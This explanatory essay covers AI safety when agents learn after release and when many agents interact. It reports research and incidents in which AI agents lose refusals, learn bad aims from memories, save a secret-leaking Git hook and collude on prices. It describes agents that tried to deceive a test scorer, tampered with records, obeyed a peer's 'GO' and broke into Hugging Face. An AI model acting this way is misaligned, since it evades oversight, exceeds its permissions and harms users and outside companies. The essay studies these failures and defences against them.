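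The researchers tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by about 0.04, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Concern about price wars therefore affects prices, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Telling agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit hardly changed GPT-4's average price (1.685 against 1.689). The instruction should have weakened any collusion that depended on weighing future punishment, although it didn't specify how strongly to prefer earlier profit.

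Prices also stayed high when demand varied at random, when one firm's product was better and when the firms used different instructions. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied markets with several goods and found that language-model agents divided the market between them. But real markets have more firms, changing products and human managers who can override a price. On the other hand, real agents may be able to message each other, and Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which language models colluded that way.

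### A cooperative agent or a merely capable one

All these agents pursued only their own reward or their own firm's profit. The agents in Weis and colleagues' study learned to cooperate with partners that could adapt and retaliate. But they played half their training games against fixed strategies. The best response to a partner that always cooperates is to defect in every round, so the same training also rewards exploiting partners that can't retaliate.

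Customers are in a similar position, since they can respond only by buying less. If both firms charge 1.79 instead of 1.47, the demand model implies that the firms together gain about 20 per period and customers lose about 28.

GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model than GPT-4, but it still priced well above the competitive level. Asking the model about the risk is no safeguard either, because when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no.

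Training with varied partners might help the company's coding agent share repairs with the other firm's agent. To find out whether the agent is cooperative in a broader sense, the company would also have to test it with partners that never retaliate and measure the effects on people outside the exchange. For example, if the company rewarded both the coding agent and the reviewing agent for every accepted patch, the two could cooperate perfectly by having the reviewer accept everything, and the engineers would have to deal with the bugs.

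## What happens to safety checks when the agent keeps changing

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it refuses dangerous requests, follows instructions and answers honestly. The results are useful only if people use the version that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) traces this assumption to the usual practice of training a model, freezing its weights, evaluating it and deploying it. A keynote abstract, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), says that many alignment techniques also assume a single static base model.

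An agent that learns after release is no longer the agent that was tested, even if its weights stay fixed. Evaluators probably tested the coding agent with an empty notes folder, but after six months its prompts contain lessons they never saw. Scheduled consolidation changes the tested weights at the first sleep period, and live training changes them at the first update.

Suppose a developer replaces a live-trained model every two hours and a full evaluation takes two weeks. The developer will have replaced the model 168 times by the time the results arrive, or about 67 times at the five-hour cycle that Cursor reports for Composer. Even if the developer evaluated every version in parallel, each report would describe a model that had been out of use for almost two weeks.

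The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks continual learning at scale is still fairly far off for the most capable models. But memory features are already common, and they are hard to test realistically. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that evaluators can invent a large set of memories but can't easily recreate the months of connected events behind real ones. One early attempt at such testing, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), compares models with and without accumulated memories.

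### How further training weakens refusals

Developers used to apply safety training near the end of the training process, so little came after it that could undo it. An agent that learns in use keeps changing the same weights after safety training, and each change could undo some of it.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning chat models on harmless data could weaken their refusals. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 to 32 billion weights for safety using GRPO, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems under many different settings. The further a model moved from its safety-trained version, measured by KL divergence, the more its safety score fell. The drop was smaller in larger models. Hou and colleagues also cite a benchmark, TRACE, in which learning one new task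 after another eroded both safety and general ability.

Agents can also become less safe by training themselves. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had invented their own coding tasks and trained on the solutions. Safety scores fell in every model, and the decline was gradual in two training runs that the researchers followed for 200 steps. Some of these models had never had the safety training that chat models receive, so forgetting that training can't fully explain the result. SEAgent, a computer-use agent, is a clearer case of an agent losing safe behavior. It originally refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but after training on tasks built around its own failures, it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites.

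Passing a test doesn't rule out such changes. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained language models to pass standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty but fail after one more training step on harmless data. After that step, the models answered harmful questions, revealed information they were supposed to have unlearned, and lied. The result shows that testing a model's answers can't establish how the next version will behave. Ordinary models aren't trained this way, so we can't infer from this result how often such failures happen by accident.

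### When a narrow lesson changes broader behaviour

An agent can also acquire new bad behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described one form of this, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example by saying that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write insecure code.

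A company is unlikely to train its agent on deliberately harmful examples. But later studies have produced emergent misalignment by rewarding models for cheating on their tasks, including in a developer's real training environments. This matters for live training because Composer found two ways to exploit its reward before Cursor corrected them. Cursor didn't report any broader misalignment.

False but harmless-looking data can have the same effect. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 27 billion weights on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. Training on the least wrong mathematics answers led to misaligned replies on 4% of unrelated questions, compared with over 60% for the most wrong.

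They then changed a single fact at a time, which is closer to how a developer might update a deployed model. For each of 12 recent events, they trained one copy of the model on answers that asserted a false outcome and another on answers that described a coherent world in which that outcome was true. Both learned to state the falsehood. A probe, which reads a model's internal activity, measured how strongly each model still represented the true outcome. Among the models trained on bare assertions, those that represented the true outcome more strongly were more misaligned ($r = 0.96$). Training on the coherent story caused less misalignment than training on bare assertions for 11 of the 12 facts.

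The tested safety filter would not have caught the problem. It flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact data set, although it and a second filter flagged 76% to 99% of examples with openly bad medical or financial advice.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the conflict between what a model says and what it represents as true causes the misalignment. This can't be the whole explanation, because the coherent story did less harm even when the surviving belief was equally strong. The researchers didn't test training on true facts about events after the model's original training, which is what most updates would contain. Their results are therefore a reason to check updates for unexpected effects, but they don't show that ordinary updates are dangerous.

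Training on factually defensible data can also change a model's behaviour broadly. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on factually defensible answers about economics with a left-wing or right-wing slant, and its answers about criminal justice and the environment shifted in the same political direction. But new knowledge doesn't always have such broad effects. In *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, a model learned that a research consortium would judge leading language models to qualify for moral personhood. Its answers about the moral importance of AIs changed significantly in some contexts and hardly at all in others.

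### Notes, tools and workflows that reduce caution

Shao and colleagues found similar problems in agents whose weights never changed. One coding agent, built on a model with 480 billion weights, worked through a set of real bugs three times and distilled strategies from its attempts. When the researchers then asked it for harmful code, it refused 54.4% of requests, compared with 99.4% without the strategies. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests.

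Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether stored experience makes agents less safe simply by lengthening the prompt and distracting the model from its safety training. They let agents collect experience from harmless tasks only and then gave them harmful ones. With stored experience in its prompt, GPT-4o completed 51% of harmful web tasks, up from 37%. With extra instructions of the same length instead, it completed 38%, so the content of the experience was responsible for the increase. That content consisted of examples of completing tasks, which seem to encourage an agent to act when it should refuse.

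All seven models tested became less safe, but not always because they had become less cautious. In some cases, the experience had only taught the agent the right output format, so it could finish a harmful task it had previously tried and failed to complete. For one model on household tasks, this accounted for 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe behaviour.

An agent can also learn a bad aim from its memories. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The researchers also wrote 40 test cases with similarly misleading histories. In more than 60% of cases, leading models took the action that had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the company, which they never did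 without the memories.

Agents can also become less safe when their tools or workflows change. When agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a more sensitive one, they handled an average of 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. Many of the tools were insecure from the start, so this figure mostly reflects careless programming that the agents preserved. In another test, an automatic method improved a programming workflow by having the model write three solutions, then combine them or choose one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% because the selection step favoured the most detailed answer, even when the detail made it more harmful.

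Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tracked harmful procedures from the task where an agent learned them to the task where it reused them. In one example, a user asks an agent to write a Git hook (a script that runs automatically when someone saves code) that sends the company's secret settings to an outside address. The agent saves this as the standard procedure. Much later, another user asks for the standard hooks, and the agent installs the hook that leaks the settings. The researchers erased everything between tasks except the skill files. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session with harmless requests. Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, a far higher share than most agents would meet.

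### Finding the cause

These failures can look alike to a user but need different repairs:

| Cause | Example in the coding agent | How to check | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten safety training | It writes malware that it used to refuse to write | The fault remains when its notes are removed | Restore earlier weights or repeat safety training |
| A newly learned bad aim | It disables tests to earn reward and hides this from engineers | The fault also appears in tasks unlike the training | Correct the reward and restore earlier weights |
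| Corrupted memory | It leaks settings because a skill file says to | The fault disappears when the file is removed | Delete the file and anything derived from it |

The categories can overlap. The customer-service agent's memory contained a bad aim, and if a developer had consolidated that memory into the weights, the aim would have been much harder to remove. Repeating safety training doesn't always fix the problem either. In one self-trained model, it raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the model's original level.

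### Whether learning can make an agent safer

Learning can also correct faults quickly. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) notes that repeating the whole alignment process is impractical when new rules or newly discovered failures require targeted corrections. A frozen agent that leaks settings keeps leaking them until the next release, whereas an agent that uses notes can receive a warning before its next job.

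The experiments suggest that such corrections help but are imprecise. When Zhao and colleagues stored examples of refusals alongside ordinary experience, the agents became safer but also refused more harmless requests. After Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, it refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4% but well short of the original 99.4%.

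People can also read and delete notes, and models seem to abandon information from notes more readily than what they learned in training. In tests that Anthropic reports, models that had learned a false fact through training defended it when challenged, while models that had only read it in their prompt gave it up under pressure. But reading notes works best when the harmful part is visible. Someone who knows to look can easily spot the Git hook that sends secret settings elsewhere, whereas nothing would stand out in a set of notes about completing harmless web tasks, even though together they made GPT-4o less safe. Summarising can also remove a warning. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists a benchmark for memories that lose the restrictions on how an agent may use their source.

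Staying close to the old policy should also help, which favours reinforcement learning if the findings in *RL's Razor* extend to safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues try to prepare a model for changes that remain within a limited KL divergence. Their method, FRPO, replaces the average reward during safety training with

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e^{-r(y)/\lambda}\big]$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and a smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to bad answers. Suppose one policy earns 1 on 95% of its answers and 0 on the rest, and another always earns 0.9. Ordinary training prefers the first, with an average of 0.95. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the formula gives the first policy about 0.58 and the second 0.9. The second is more robust because later training can't turn a few very bad answers into many if there are none to begin with.

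Models trained with FRPO kept more of their safety after later fine-tuning than models trained with GRPO. But the protection depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model, and hundreds of updates could take it beyond the range FRPO allows for. Direction matters too, since Yu and colleagues show that a short step in a direction important to old skills can do more damage than a long step in another direction.

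### Checking each update

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits on how far a deployed model may drift from the version evaluators tested, and a new evaluation for any model that exceeds them. It also suggests separating the parts of a model that learn from those that keep it safe. That would be easier if developers could locate safety behaviour in the weights. In principle, they could then check after every update whether the mechanisms behind refusals were still intact, but no existing tool can do this reliably.

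Limits can also apply to what an agent stores. Mao and colleagues' method checks each new skill for unsafe steps and removes them if it can. When a later task needs a skill, the method ranks the stored skills by both usefulness and risk. Harm in new sessions fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The repairs sometimes removed steps that harmless tasks needed, so a second version first tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks. This version cut harm by almost as much, 16 percentage points, and lowered success on harmless tasks by at most 1.3 points.

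Regression tests check whether an update has damaged something that used to work. They have to be short enough to run on every version, and what they detect depends on which earlier version is used for comparison. Suppose the coding agent refuses 99% of 1,000 dangerous requests, and each update lowers its true refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 0.3 points, so a comparison with the previous version would usually miss the decline. After 168 updates, the true rate would be about 82%. A comparison with the original version would reveal the decline within a day or two.

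Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a test wrongly rejects 5% of good updates, it will reject about eight of the 168. The developer must also keep the tests out of the training data, or the agent may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Even then, general tests can miss faults that depend on context. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite a study in which, after harmless follow-up training, standard questions no longer revealed emergent misalignment, but questions that resembled the original training data still did.

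Staged release limits the damage from faults that tests miss, because a new version goes to a few users first. It works better for common faults than for rare ones. If a version causes serious harm in one job out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 jobs has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A longer trial would catch more, but a developer who replaces the model every two hours has no time for one.

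If a fault appears, the developer can return to an earlier version. For an agent with memory, this means restoring the notes, skills and tools along with the weights, since a corrupted skill file would otherwise survive the rollback. It therefore helps to record which stored files and training data went with each version of the weights. Without such records, the company couldn't tell which update caused the leak or which earlier version was safe.

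All these checks test a version that already exists. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues want evaluators to test how a system is likely to change. Evaluators would run copies of the system through long periods of simulated use, pausing the learning at intervals to measure how behaviour had shifted. A second model would then use these records to predict how deployed copies will develop.

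A test of the customer-service agent at release would have found nothing wrong, while a simulation of 100 rounds found the collapse. But the collapse followed a single refund, so a simulation without a similar event might have missed it. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that tiny differences in experience could lead two copies of an agent to behave very differently, which would make long-range prediction impossible. They recommend designing learning methods that avoid this sensitivity and adding automatic switches that pause or reverse learning.

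### What the law says about systems that learn

The EU AI Act directly addresses learning after release, but mainly for high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, credit decisions and education, and AI in some regulated products. A bug-fixing agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked the company's job applicants would.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before release to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

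Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The hiring agent's provider might specify what data it will learn from, how accurate it must remain and how much its error rates may differ between groups. Stating only that the weights will change every two hours would hardly determine the system's performance in advance, but regulators and courts have yet to settle how much detail is enough.

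Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. If the hiring agent ranks older applicants too low, the company hires fewer of them, and the agent then has fewer examples of older employees doing well. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

An amending law has postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article on the EU's Digital Omnibus. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

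The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan describe the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan should also specify whether changes will happen automatically and whether all devices will receive the same ones.

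For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a program that detects strokes on brain scans so that it works with new scanners. The plan could require the program to find at least 90% of strokes in a separate set of scans before each release. Changing the program to diagnose tumours would fall outside the plan and generally need a new application.

Both laws let a regulator or provider assess a plan for changes in advance instead of assessing every new version. This suits a stroke detector, which has one task and a clear measure of success. The coding agent is much harder to cover because its developer can't list everything it might learn from thousands of different jobs, and a plan broad enough to cover everything would place few limits on how the agent could change.

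## What happens to oversight when many agents interact

Safety tests and approval plans usually cover one agent at a time. The software company's coding, reviewing and testing agents could each pass such a test and still fail as a group, partly because rare faults add up and partly because agents affect one another.

### From one agent's failure rate to a group's

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something seriously wrong in a given week. If 1,200 such agents work independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

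$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1200} \approx 0.70$$

An evaluator who watched a single agent for 100 weeks would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all.

The formula assumes that agents fail independently. Copies of one model break this assumption because they share weights. Suppose the model fails only after reading a certain misleading web page, there is a 0.1% chance that the page appears in a given week, and all 1,200 copies read it if it does. The chance of at least one failure in a week drops from 70% to 0.1%, but every copy then fails together. The average is 1.2 failures a week in both cases. The chance that ten or more agents fail in the same week is one in a thousand for the copies and less than one in a million for independent agents.

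Agents also influence one another. If each failing agent leads $m$ others to fail on average, then $n$ agents that each fail on their own with probability $p$ produce about

$$\frac{np}{1-m}$$

failures in total, as long as $m$ is below 1 and the group is large. With 1,200 agents and $p = 0.001$, that is 2.4 failures at $m = 0.5$ and 12 at $m = 0.9$. Above 1, a failure can spread through most of the group. The growth of errors in agent teams is a mild form of the same process. A test of one agent can't measure $m$, because the agent has nobody to influence and nobody to follow.

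### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when the coding and testing agents edit the same file and break the build. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when the two firms' agents each leave a shared library's faults to the other. In collusion, agents cooperate when people wanted them to compete, as the pricing programs did when they kept prices high.

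Even if each agent is faithful to its owner, agents can conflict, because their owners may want incompatible things. They can also collude, as the pricing programs did while serving their owners well.

Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors that make these failures more likely. An incident 17 months after their report provides examples of most of them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

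In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from those 198.

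On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help in the agents' shared storage system. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research. They found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

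Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the following days looking for a way to deceive this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the later work did not improve their score.

An agent with a large remaining budget soon became the organiser. It took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents that accepted these assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the organiser.

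The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, grew out of these projects. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet and posted them. The next day agents broke into the company's systems, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join, bringing the total to about 700. Early on 12 July many agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

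OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive somewhat differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to look up solutions, and that their beliefs about the scorer led them to continue. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. It had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 showed interest in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The model classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60. METR didn't have time to check these classifications, and says the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart.

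### How the agents affected one another

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but a message from another agent could be enough to get them to go ahead. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent, which had no more authority than the first, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and ran the code.

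Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help the group. They volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, and a few agents recruited others who had little budget left. METR saw no sign of free-riding, the usual problem in teams that share a reward. These agents had separate tasks and scores, so based on reward alone, they had even less reason to help than members of such teams.

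Agents also sometimes restrained each other. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a data set, and another refused on ethical grounds. A few agents saw what the group was doing and declined to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack.

The table gives one case for each of Hammond and colleagues' risk factors. Six of the cases come from the accounts by METR and OpenAI. The clearest case of destabilising dynamics is the "flash crash" in American markets in May 2010, and Hammond and colleagues cite a study of it.

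| Risk factor | Meaning | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know what others don't | Agents set off their own alarms while testing them, and others took these for evidence about the scorer |
| Network effects | A small change in a network changes the whole group | After one agent's breakthrough, the share of active agents in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours bad behaviour | Training had rewarded some agents for cheating |
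| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Automated traders reacted to one another as share prices plunged and then recovered |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't rely on promises, or keep promises they shouldn't | An agent tried to delay a self-defeating experiment, and another pressed it to honour its promise |
| Emergent agency | A group gains goals or abilities that its members lack | The group learned part of how the scorer ran, from agents that had to end their own runs to find out |
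| Multi-agent security | Groups create new weaknesses and forms of attack | An agent posted under another's name by mistake and triggered an unwanted action |

Although the agents weren't competitors, the incident as a whole comes closest to collusion, because they cooperated where OpenAI wanted them to work separately. There was also plenty of miscoordination within the group. Agents overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before carrying it out.

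### What the incident leaves open

It isn't clear how far the agents had learned to coordinate before July. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an official tool. OpenAI's technical report describes a review of past training that found rare cases in which agents without that tool had improvised other channels, and training then reinforced the habit. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant while the more serious kinds rose sharply. OpenAI believes that the habit generalised from team training. That is plausible, but nobody has reported testing it by training a similar model without the team tasks and checking whether it still looks for partners. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and METR couldn't run the main model.

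The group got better at coordinating during the incident. One agent set up an inbox for its own messages to avoid searching a crowded board. Some hours later, another agent saw a similar inbox and copied the idea. A later set of agents found the board after 13 July and adopted the first set's method of signing messages. As far as the reports describe, this improvement came through the board and not through training, so the board served as persistent state for the whole group. A group can evidently keep learning while each member's weights stay fixed, and after some of the members have gone.

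There are also limits on how far the result generalises. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the case provides little evidence about agents from different developers. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most a few per cent of those launched, and agents stuck on impossible tasks were overrepresented among them. METR believes the group reached some results that a single agent probably couldn't have, but it can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much was distraction.

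OpenAI had also switched off its product safeguards. It reports that using the software and instructions from its products can reduce a model's tendency to attack outside systems in this test more than a hundredfold. By the earlier calculation, cutting a failure rate of 0.1% to 0.001% would reduce the chance of at least one failure among 1,200 independent agents from 70% to about 1.2%. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reduction holds when an agent is reading messages from hundreds of others that have already attacked outside systems.

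### Agent identities and records of requests

An agent identity would link each agent to an owner, a model version and a set of permissions. The agents on the board needed something similar. After the case of mistaken impersonation, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 posted the keys for checking their signatures. Signatures proved that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had the right to give orders, because nobody outside the group vouched for any of the keys.

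If owners issued identities to their agents, the coding agent could refuse a request from an agent that had no authority over it. But identities help only with agents that use them, and the attackers used other people's credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents only on 20 July.

Overseers also need a record of what each agent asked the others to do. Suppose the testing agent misreads a message from the reviewer and tells the coding agent to delete a test, which it does. The coding agent's own log would contain the instruction but no explanation for it. METR reconstructed this kind of record across agents by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so discovered the organiser's reach.

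The reconstruction took METR's team six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The team had around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change with an innocent description, and a copy of the model reviewing the case suggested that this was less worrying because the agent had approval from the board.

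Agents can also tamper with records. METR found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, all apparently small tests. Records therefore have to be kept where agents can't alter them. If several companies' agents work together, the records will contain each company's confidential code and messages, which gives the companies a reason not to share them.

Even good records don't help if nobody understands what they mean. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to agents that were using the shared storage as a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. When they investigated a more serious breach on 5 July, they repaired the technical faults, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't understand why the messages mattered.

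Monitoring each agent separately might have been enough this time, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. A reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, worries about future cases in which no single transcript reveals the wrongdoing. For example, one agent could check a file, another could copy it and a third could post it, and each could look harmless on its own.

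### Limits on contact and tests of whole groups

A group of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 pairs that could influence each other. Dividing the agents into teams of ten with no contact between teams reduces this to 5,400 pairs, and a bad idea can then reach at most nine other agents. But a team that discovers the undocumented build flag couldn't tell the others. The barriers also have to work. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no contact at all, and the pricing programs coordinated without sending any messages.

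OpenAI has responded with stricter isolation, and is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is broken. Distrust lowers $m$ even where isolation fails. But too much distrust would make agents ignore genuine warnings from their peers, so they have to learn which ones to believe, and that again depends on reliable identities.

Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents together, including in open-ended simulations, and checking how well the simulations match real use. This is difficult because evaluators must test whole groups. If a group failure occurs in 1% of runs, evaluators need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,200 agents in each run, that means 360,000 agent runs. The results may also soon be out of date, because agents' behavior drifts after release and a change to any one agent can affect the whole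 group.

A simpler test would place one real agent among scripted peers and measure how often it follows a bad request. The company could learn in an afternoon whether its coding agent obeys a stranger's "GO". The test would give a rough estimate of $m$ but miss plans that develop over days and require many agents.

### Rules for markets of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) plan for much larger groups. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that buy and borrow one another's skills. In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and an orchestrator writes the financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Most safety work instead assumes that AGI will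 arrive as a single model from a single developer.

Such a system might have no clear start date and no single developer to test it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

They propose four layers of defence: the design of the market where agents trade, basic safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would be insulated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check payments, code and messages before they affected anything outside the market. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), predicts that the strictness of this insulation will vary by sector, with high-risk sectors starting with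 sealed trials.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the layers protect well only if they fail for different reasons. Four layers that each miss 10% of problems would together miss 0.01% if their failures were independent, but up to 10% if they all had the same blind spot. A monitor built from the same model as the agents it watches is likely to share some of their blind spots, as METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests.

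Human checks would also be slow. At one minute per message, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read 70,000 messages, and OpenAI's agents produced that many messages and files in less than a week. Checking only what leaves the market would take less work, but it would not reveal plans the agents form inside it.

Market incentives also might not restrain agents like these. A fine deters an agent that cares about its own balance, but some of OpenAI's agents knowingly sacrificed their own results for the group. Agents that do respond to profit may learn to collude, as the pricing programs did. The incident isn't a test of the patchwork idea, because the agents were nearly identical copies rather than specialists with different skills.

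### When several owners share the responsibility

Tomašev and colleagues mention the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for a result that many parties produced. Suppose the coding agent writes a faulty payment script, a vendor's reviewing agent approves it, and another firm's agent installs it without running the tests. If customers lose money, each owner can point out that its agent usually performs well and that another agent should have caught the fault.

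One way to assign blame is to ask whether the harm would have happened without each agent's mistake. This test has the same weakness as difference rewards: if either of two agents' errors would have caused the loss alone, it blames neither agent. Shapley values would divide the blame between them, but the owners would dispute the estimates used to calculate them. A simpler rule would let customers recover the whole loss from any one of the owners, who could then divide it among themselves. This would protect customers better, but a small firm might avoid working with other firms' agents if it could be made to pay for all their mistakes.

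The Hugging Face case was comparatively easy to investigate because one company, OpenAI, ran practically all the agents and admitted it. Even so, the outside inquiry depended on the cooperation of OpenAI, which set the dates, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the redactions it didn't flag left out nothing important to its conclusions. The inquiry covered only seven questions, which METR and OpenAI had agreed on. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If a failure involved four companies' agents, investigators would need records from all four, and any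 one company could leave a gap in the account by refusing.
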